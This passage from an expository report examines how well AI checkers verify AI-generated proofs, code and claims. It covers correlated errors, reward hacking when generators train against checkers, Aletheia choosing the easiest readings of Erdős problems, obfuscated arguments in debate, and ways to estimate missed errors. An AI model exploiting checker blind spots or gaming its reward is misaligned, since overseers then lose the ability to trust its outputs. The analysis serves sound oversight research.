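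A checker's bias toward its own style may add to the effect, but it would need a different remedy. Rewriting every answer in the same style might remove that bias, but a checker that is wrong about a fact will probably still accept the false claim after the rewrite. Shared origin also does not always make a checker lenient. On GitHub, three of the four AI products that both wrote and reviewed code commented more on their own code than on other code.

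### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

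Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

Programs from both universities shared faults, although the students had not copied from one another. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that people working separately make the same mistakes on the harder parts of a problem. They also suggest that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the errors that survive testing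 are more likely to be shared than the original errors were.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and five coding tools to write programs in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. In a run of a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Shared failures occurred across different models, tools and programming languages.

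Most of these errors came from one geometric test. Each program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

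Voting still reduced failures. Across all possible groups of three programs, a majority vote averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. A vote among all 48 programs would have made no mistakes on these inputs, because 27 of them never failed. But if most of the voting programs had shared the geometry mistake, the vote would have produced the same wrong answer.

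### Errors that the checker has no way to see

A checker can also miss an error because it lacks the evidence to detect it, which is a separate problem from sharing a mistaken belief with the system it checks. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied the effect of missing evidence in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by giving the same judges an AI's output with and without the material that the output was supposed to respect.

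In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noted that one gave a range of \$100 to \$300 per square foot.

The researchers tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had already compared with source documents. They averaged each judge's success rates at flagging unsupported claims and at leaving supported ones alone, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 57% and 59% without the documents and between 78% and 80% with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

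Judges without the source often raised false alarms as well. On news summaries, one judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it had only the summary and 31% when it also had the article.

Acting on such complaints can make the work worse. In one experiment, models revised their answers to requests with specific requirements, using feedback from a judge that had seen neither the request nor the requirements. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. The drop was nearly as large when the judge saw the request but not the requirements.

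The researchers work at the company Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they made from their theory failed. There is stronger evidence that showing the judge the source helps. The benefit appeared in all eleven parts of the collection of 1,100 claims, and the scores came from the collection's own labels.

When a checker misses an error, a developer can investigate why by giving it the document it lacked and running it again. If the checker now finds the error, it lacked evidence the first time. If it still accepts the claim, it may share the generator's mistake or be unable to use the document. Adding a checker from another company won't fix the problem of missing evidence if that checker doesn't get the document either.

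### Which remedies have measured support

Giving the checker better information has the clearest support of any remedy. It also explains why AI auditors of research papers did so much better with logs and code than with the manuscript alone. But some kinds of added information can make a checker less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct, human-written summary as well as the news article, it flagged 70% of correct sentences as errors, up from 31% with only the article, probably because the summary left those facts out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

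The checker does not always need the whole source. In one test, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source. A checker that saw only these sentences kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, though it raised somewhat more false alarms.

A stronger checker also helps, as long as it has the evidence it needs. False agreement cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. If the checker in the first example accepted 2% of false claims instead of 5%, false agreement could not exceed 2%, even if the generator shared all its mistakes. That is less than the 2.5% from the original checker at a correlation of 0.3. When Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of models' answers, false agreement was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least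 as correlated.

Kohli's result supports the same conclusion, since the best judge matched or beat the panel of nine. However, finding the best judge requires some ground truth, and a judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. More accurate models also make more similar mistakes, so replacing both the generator and the checker with newer models may help less than their individual scores suggest.

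The evidence for using a different method is more mixed. Kumar and colleagues compared a language model with a small program that only tests whether each claim follows from the source. The program found about as many errors (93%, compared with 92% for the language model) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms, but it failed on summaries that reworded their sources. These figures don't show whether the two methods miss different errors, or how much a team would gain from using both. The proof checkers for Lean are a more direct example. An independently written kernel caught several bugs in the official one, but both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

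Changing the prompt does not necessarily make checkers' errors more independent. When Kohli had the nine judges reason step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated, and the panel's value fell from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9.

Running code is an external check that can expose a mistake all the models share. None of these studies compared shared errors with and without running code, so the evidence for this is indirect. In the missile experiments, a million runs exposed faults that 200 tests had missed, but only because the researchers had a reference program that gave the right answers. Without one, running several versions reveals an error only when their outputs differ. A difference proves that at least one version is wrong and gives people a specific input to examine.

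Simply switching to a checker from another company has the weakest support. Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing checkers by measuring their accuracy and shared errors on material like the work they will check. For example, a team could collect 200 known mistakes by its generator and count how many each candidate checker catches. If one catches 150 and another catches 180, the second is probably the better choice, even if it comes from the same company as the generator. If the team later trains the generator against that checker, it should repeat the test with new mistakes, because training can create errors that the checker misses.

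## Training a generator against an AI checker

When outputs aren't optimized to pass an AI checker, the errors it misses are more or less accidental. This is no longer true once its verdicts determine which outputs are kept or which ones earn the generator a reward.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs of a hard theorem, and 10 of them are right. A checker passes all 10 and rejects 98% of the wrong ones. About 20 of the 990 wrong proofs still pass, so about 20 of the 30 proofs that pass are wrong. If 700 of the 1,000 proofs had been right, the same checker would have passed only 6 wrong ones, and more than 99% of the proofs that passed would have been correct. People usually generate many candidates because the problem is hard and correct answers are rare, which is also when an answer that passes is most likely to be wrong.

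Selection chooses among proofs the generator would have written anyway, whereas training changes what it writes. Rewarding every proof that passes can make the 10 correct proofs and the 20 convincing wrong ones more common in the same proportion. By the time all 1,000 proofs pass, about 667 of them are wrong. The checker's recall on this generator's errors has then fallen from 98% to zero, even though the checker has not changed. The share of wrong proofs is even higher if convincing mistakes are easier to produce than correct proofs.

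Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It happened in the prover–verifier experiments when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for convincing the verifier.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that uses an AI checker to select its answers. It works in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean.

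1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A verifier reads the finished solution and looks for flaws.
3. If it finds any, a reviser tries to repair the solution, and the verifier looks again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or when Aletheia reaches a preset number of attempts and reports that it has failed.

All three parts use a Gemini model. The verifier still helps, because a model given the finished solution without the reasoning behind it finds flaws that it missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

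Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems in a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of its answers were right. In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave it a much harder test, the 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Erdős's conjectures. Mathematicians then graded the 212 solutions that the verifier had approved (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

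| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No approved solution | 488 |
| Approved, but too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Approved, but fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Approved and correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 |
| Approved and correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 200 solutions that people could grade, 68.5% were wrong and 6.5% answered the intended question. The rarity of correct solutions probably explains much of this, as in the example of the 1,000 proofs. Repeated attempts may have contributed too. If a verifier catches 90% of flawed drafts and its misses are independent, a generator that submits ten flawed drafts will get at least one through 65% of the time.

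Some of the 50 solutions to the wrong problem came from copying errors or omissions in the database's statements, which made the problems too easy. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia chose one Erdős had not intended. Feng and colleagues found that it tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, and they compare this to reward hacking. A formal proof would not have helped, because these solutions were correct for the problem as Aletheia had read it.

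Feng and colleagues at first counted five of the 13 useful solutions as new and found the other eight in the existing literature. One problem was almost the same as a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The later paper reduced the number of new solutions to four. The team spent longer searching the literature and working out what each problem meant than checking the mathematics.

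The loop improved on a model working without it. Gemini Deep Think, using the same base model and about twice as much computing per problem, solved 8 of the 13. The researchers chose these 13 problems because Aletheia had solved them, so the comparison favors Aletheia.

### First Proof

Two months later, a group of mathematicians set AI systems a public test called First Proof, with ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not yet published. According to Scientific American, the models the organizers tried themselves produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct.

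OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems and posted ten attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it writes that at least five have a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

ChatGPT had helped verify the attempts, and for some problems people at OpenAI had picked the best of several, so we can't judge ChatGPT's reliability as a checker from the mistaken proof. But the mistake shows that a wrong proof can pass an AI check and human selection when the people choosing aren't specialists in the subject. OpenAI says correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review.

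The organizers controlled a second round more tightly. Harvard FAS reports that they ran every query themselves on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic teams. They considered human referees essential because AI systems can take unusual routes to a proof and invent facts. Nature reports that the models invented things even when instructed to check their references.

Later systems are far stronger, and they rely less on an AI's opinion of a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all came with Lean proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes LeanMarathon, a system that produced complete Lean proofs of seven theorems related to four Erdős problems. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October manuscripts, whereas 137 of Aletheia's 200 gradable solutions were wrong. These figures aren't directly comparable,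 because nobody has graded all 722 manuscripts, but the improvement is clearly large.

### Training the checker too

Developers can retrain the checker as the generator improves. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in ordinary language. They wanted to reward sound reasoning, since a model rewarded only for correct final answers can reach those answers through bad arguments.

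Mathematicians first scored a collection of AI-written proofs. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. A verifier then learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. If $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error in a proof. If a proof divides by zero in its third line, a verifier that misses this, reports an error in a correct seventh line and gives the proof a 0 still earns the full reward. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They trained it on examples of the verifier's criticisms that mathematicians had graded. The verifier's reward became the product of $R_{\text{score}}$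 and the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score supported by an invented error could now earn nothing.

The average grade of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades and had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the increase could reflect criticisms that the meta-verifier grades more highly without their being any better. Grades from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

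The proof generator also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The self-assessment scored high only if it predicted the verifier's score and described the proof's faults accurately.

| Proof and self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verifier finds the proof flawed; generator admits the flaw | 0.24 |
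| Verifier finds the proof flawed; generator calls it perfect | 0 |
| Verifier finds the proof perfect; generator agrees | 1 |

The table covers the case where the proof scores either 0 or 1 and the meta-verifier accepts every accurate self-assessment. Admitting a fault earns a higher reward than denying it, but only if the verifier has detected the fault. A wrong proof that the verifier accepts as correct earns the full reward of 1.

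To reduce such cases, Shao and colleagues kept training the verifier on the generator's newest proofs. In the last two rounds, AI replaced the human graders completely. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of them, the proof got the lowest score the verifier had given it. If it confirmed none, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and it reports that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment.

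Repeated checks help with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If one check has a 5% chance of catching a fault, 64 independent checks have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of mistake, more checks won't help. The faulty proof gets a score of 1, and the next round trains the verifier to accept it. The meta-verifier can't prevent this, because it examines only the faults the verifier reports.

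The finished system generated 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human graders found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, so the verifier was still useful on these problems after training. Competition problems always have a fairly short solution, though, so a pass is more trustworthy on them than on an open problem.

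### Panels of judges

A panel of judges is another possible defense, since if one judge misses a mistake, the others may catch it. Kohli found that nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, even in a test that involved no attempt to exploit them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what happens when a generator writes $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score.

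The winning answer is likely to be one that the judges overrated. Let each judge's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with those of the other judges. With $J$ judges, the variance of the average error is

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

If errors average zero and extreme ones are no more common than in a bell curve, the panel overrates the winner by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. The table gives this limit in points, assuming each judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point.

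| Panel | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Nine judges, independent errors | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges lower the limit by about a third, and adding more, however many, hardly lowers it further. A longer search raises the limit slowly, only doubling it when the number of candidates goes from 10 to 10,000.

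The limit still applies to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay within the same range at every step. Training a generator may break this condition by pushing it toward the kinds of answers the judges overrate most.

If nine judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, their scores can't show whether it deserves an 8 or whether all nine overrated it by two points. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores and disagreements within a panel cannot identify an error that all the judges share. Gorbett and colleagues proved a similar result for true-or-false verdicts. Identifying such an error requires outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption.

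### Separate checkers for training and deployment

Trębacz and colleagues distinguish the checkers OpenAI uses in training from the reviewer it gives engineers, because a false alarm in training doesn't waste an engineer's time.

Using separate models also helps against reward hacking, which Trębacz named in the November 2025 talk as a risk for code review. In the example of the 1,000 proofs, about 20 wrong ones passed the first checker. A second checker that caught 15 of them and kept the 10 correct proofs would leave 15 proofs, two-thirds of them correct. If the generator's pass rate keeps rising with the training checker but not with the second checker, the generator is probably learning to exploit the training checker.

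This works only as long as the second checker stays out of training. If developers reward the generator for passing the second checker, or repeatedly use that checker's verdicts to choose between versions of the generator, the generator can come to exploit the second checker's mistakes too. Two checkers built on the same model may also share so many errors that the second catches little that the first misses.

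### Debate

A generator can also train against an opponent instead of a fixed checker. In the debate method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge does not have to understand the whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing their dispute. If they disagree about an argument with a million steps and each round narrows the dispute to a tenth of the remaining steps, the judge has only one step to check after six rounds.

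*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the calculation, and the critic disputes a step that uses an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

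A dishonest debater can defeat this method with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The debater divides all the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. The opponent can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is practically impossible. If the rules require the opponent to attack one range, the attack will usually fail and the false claim will win.

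Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it had come up in debates between people, so it does not require an unusually cunning AI.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed different rules in 2025. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each part of the argument is true instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, then has to say which of those probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

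In the 600-digit number example, the estimator can reject the main claim and give each of the ten ranges roughly a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't tell which probabilities to challenge. Its guesses are no better than chance, so on average it gains nothing by lying.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain the scoring in a blog post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In each round, the judge decides whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier ones. The prover gains points if they don't fit and it predicted the direction of the error, and loses the same number if it was wrong. Each round counts for more than twice as much as the one before, so one late success outweighs all earlier losses. An estimator that wrongly rejects a true claim can stay consistent for a while by rating the claim's parts too low. But the prover can keep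 following those parts until the judge reaches one that is simple and plainly true.

This works for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. A proof with 100 necessary steps is not stable. Suppose the proof is correct, but an estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right and treats the steps as independent. It would then give the whole proof only a 37% chance, and could reject it even though each estimate is off by just one percentage point. An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence is much safer, because doubts about a few of them matter little. In a comment on the post, Barnes points out that the condition excludes any proof in which every step must be correct, and does not think the new rules solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments.

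The method rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true, so it doesn't need stability to stop a dishonest prover, but it loses some correct answers. It does need the two debaters to have similar knowledge and computing power. Irving writes in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot resist.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors.

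*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports what it describes as the first attempt to train models with these rules. The debaters were copies of a small Llama model with one billion parameters, arguing about the answers to reading-comprehension questions. Larger AI models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. The prover often divided a claim into parts that had little to do with the claim. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

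Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and they deny that the models' small size explains it. Their experiment can't settle the cause, because a model that can't divide a claim into relevant parts hasn't really played the debate game, and the debates were too short to include obfuscated arguments. They acknowledge that their result does not refute the theory.

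Results for simpler forms of debate are mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate helped judges on standard question sets. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for an answer. Judges were less accurate with debate in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Debate also made it harder for judges to notice when the AI systems were wrong, which is the main thing it is supposed to help with.

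### What closes the loop in research agents

Some research agents use the result of one experiment to choose the next, so the test they apply to each result affects every later experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, found that nine of the 24 working systems did this. Seven of the nine based the choice on an internal measure, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer. The developers of another system claimed that it also used results this way, but what they released did not show how.

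Only the ninth, CAMEO, used an outside test of its scientific hypotheses. It searches for new materials and uses physical measurements to choose its next experiment. CAMEO dates from 2020 and contains no language model. A newer system, ChatBattery, also uses laboratory work, but only to confirm its final candidate, so the results can't be used to correct the search.

The survey's categories are rough. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only five. Also, not all seven systems depend on an AI's opinion, since a program can calculate a benchmark score. But a system can exploit a scoring program, not only an AI judge, and three of the research systems that Meng and colleagues audited did so.

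### Whether the chain must end outside AI

Using one AI to check another raises the question of what checks the checker. DeepSeek added a meta-verifier for this, but the meta-verifier is also a language model, and adding a third model to grade it would raise the same question.

Afrin and Shihab's proof is the best reason to think that a chain of AI checkers has to end in something other than an AI's judgment. If every model in the chain makes the same mistake, adding another model that also makes it will not reveal it. The successful systems in this area started with input from outside the chain. DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier both learned from mathematicians' grades, and mathematicians discovered how few of Aletheia's approved solutions were good.

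One objection is that each step up the chain of checkers can be easier than the last. Deciding whether a reported fault is real takes less skill than finding it, so a meta-verifier can be more reliable than the verifier it grades. DeepSeek used no human graders in its last two rounds, and the resulting proofs still satisfied experts. But this argument covers only the faults that some checker reports, because a fault that no checker notices never reaches the next step.

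Human judges are imperfect final checkers too. UK AISI lists systematic human error as a major unsolved problem for debate, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes good human input among the conditions for the method to work. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner gives the example of human judges who tend to believe claims that sound positive and doubt ones that sound negative. A prover that writes the claims can exploit this bias. Training against such judges would reward it for doing so, just as training against a flawed AI checker would reward it for exploiting the checker's flaws.

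The two objections show that an outside test can be imperfect and isn't needed for every output, but they don't show that developers can do without one. A developer can have an AI checker do most of the work and then test a random sample of the outputs it approves, using a method that doesn't share its mistakes. For a mathematical proof, that method might be Lean together with a mathematician who reads the formal statement. For a scientific claim, it might be a new measurement.

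The developer has to repeat this test as training continues. In the example of the 1,000 proofs, the checker's recall was 98% when training began and later dropped to zero. A developer who measured recall only at the start would still believe it was 98%. The developer also has to keep the results of the outside test out of the reward, or the generator may learn to pass that test too.

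## Estimating how many errors the checkers missed

Some errors usually remain after a generator's work has passed every check. A developer can estimate how many by planting known errors, by comparing what two checkers found, or by having people examine a random sample of the work that passed. Each method relies on a different assumption, so the estimates can differ widely.

### Planting known errors

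Suppose a developer plants 50 errors in a large program, and a checker finds 40 of them, or 80%. The checker also finds 60 real errors, which people confirm. If it finds real errors as often as planted ones, those 60 are 80% of the total. The program therefore had 75 real errors, and 15 remain. In general, a checker with recall $r$ that has found $F$ real errors has missed about

$$F \times \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

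If the checker's recall on real errors is only 50%, the same 60 finds mean that 60 errors remain, four times as many.

Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported 4.7 errors per machine-learning paper, and about 3.9 of those were real if its 83% precision holds generally. It missed another 2.6 per paper if it caught 60% of real errors, as it did with planted ones, and nearly 6 if it caught 40%.

The gap between planted and real errors can be much larger than that. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds the answers it distrusts. They planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers, and the system withheld 426 of the altered answers (89%). But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own 410 wrong answers, or about 179. Someone who assumed that those 179 were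 89% of all the wrong answers would have estimated that about 23 got through, when the true number was about 231.

Half of the planted errors were kinds that simple programs always caught, such as a query to a table that does not exist. The model rarely made that mistake. The system also withheld 35.7% of correct answers, so it was barely better than chance at picking out the real errors. Another AI model labeled the answers as right or wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large for a few mislabeled answers to explain.

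The result also depends on how subtle the planted errors are. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was too easy to be useful, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important information. The best system then found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all deletions, such as the removal of one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants subtle, clear and blatant errors, which at least lets researchers measure recall separately for each.

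Measuring recall separately for each type of error also helps. If a checker finds 10% of planted omissions and six real ones, the estimate is 60 real omissions in total. Litvak points out that this method fails for types of error no system can find, because there are no detected errors to scale up.

Developers should not tell the checker how many errors they planted. In a proofreading test described in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 the correct number of errors raised its score for reporting that number from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the errors stayed at 0.20.

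### Comparing two checkers

A developer can also estimate the total from real errors alone. Suppose one checker finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and both find 24 of the same errors. The second checker found 24 of the first one's 40 errors, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all errors, its 30 errors are 60% of the total, so the total is about 50. The two checkers together found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about four remain.

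Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this method to the mathematician George Pólya. If the checkers find $a$ and $b$ errors, and $c$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\frac{ab}{c} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992. The estimate is approximate even when the method's assumptions hold. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a standard formula for the margin of error, which in this example puts the total between about 45 and 55. Since the checkers have already found 46 errors, between zero and about nine could remain.

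The method assumes that the second checker is no more likely to find an error the first checker found than one the first checker missed. In practice, some errors are easy for both checkers to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and each checker finds 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Real errors | First checker finds | Second checker finds | Both find |
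|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 82 |

The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122 errors. The checkers found 118 different errors, so only about four seem to remain, but 82 actually do. The easy errors create a large overlap, which makes both checkers look far more thorough than they are.

Errors that neither checker can detect make the estimate even less accurate. If this program had 50 more of them, the checkers would still find the same errors, and the estimate would stay at 122. The measurements of false agreement showed that AI models often share errors, so an estimate from two AI checkers is likely to be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that any such estimate needs an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

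False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If each checker in the first example also reported ten false errors, with none in common, the calculation would give 50 × 40 / 24, or about 83 errors instead of 50. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* while counting where parts of a Lean proof use one another. About 18% of the matches from a simple text search were false, and the estimate was 22% too high.

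A small overlap is therefore hard to interpret. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the bug records in their answer key, a person rejected 12 as invalid and an AI agent rejected 17, with only six in common. The formula gives an estimate of 34 invalid records. The small overlap could mean that both reviewers missed many invalid records or that they rejected some valid ones. Someone would have to settle the disputed cases before using the estimate.

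### Examining a random sample

A random sample avoids the question of which errors are easy for an AI to find. Suppose 10,000 outputs have passed every check, and experts examine 300 of them at random. If 1% of the outputs were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in the sample would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If the experts find no errors, they can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. For other large samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, nearly 100 of the 10,000 outputs could still be wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take an error-free sample of about 3,000.

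If the experts find three errors instead, the best estimate is a rate of 1%, or 100 wrong outputs, though the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 290. If the checkers had already caught 400 wrong outputs, their estimated recall on real errors is about 400 out of 500, or 80%, with a plausible range of 58% to 95%.

The main weakness is that experts miss errors too. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. Two experts can check the same items separately and record the errors each one finds. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that knowing which defects both inspectors found should make the estimate more precise. But this again assumes that the two people miss different errors.

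### How much expert work an AI judge can save

Experts could examine fewer outputs if an AI judge did some of the grading. The judge's mistakes would bias the result, but a small sample of expert verdicts can correct for them. Suppose a judge passes 83% of 10,000 answers. Experts examine a random 200 of the 10,000 answers and accept 77%, while the judge passes 85% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 8 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is that 83 − 8 = 75% of all the answers are acceptable.

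Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, any unbiased method of this kind can at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed. With such a judge, 200 expert verdicts and an unlimited number of AI verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 400 expert verdicts alone would.

How much AI verdicts reduce the number of expert verdicts needed depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited AI verdicts, each expert verdict can do the work of up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ expert verdicts used alone. Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one-half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging.

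Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. How much the judge helps depends on which 100 answers it misjudges.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | What 200 expert verdicts are worth |
|---|---|
| It passes everything, including all 100 wrong answers | 200 verdicts |
| It passes 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones | about 250 verdicts |
| It rejects all 100 wrong answers, but also 100 right ones | 360 verdicts |

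A judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time here but provides no information. Even the most useful of these judges raises one false alarm for every real error it catches. High agreement with experts therefore doesn't show that a judge will save much work.

A more accurate judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises to 20. In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, though, the saving rarely exceeded a factor of two and was often much smaller. The main exceptions were strong judges assessing much weaker models.

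The limit matters most for the newest models, because no clearly better judge exists for them. It doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with factoring a large number. It also applies only to measuring an error rate, so a judge that saves little work there may still find many individual errors for people to fix.

### Audits that can stop at any time

Experts often prefer to follow up on suspicious results and stop when they have seen enough. This invalidates ordinary statistical tests. Someone who tests for significance after every case and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong.

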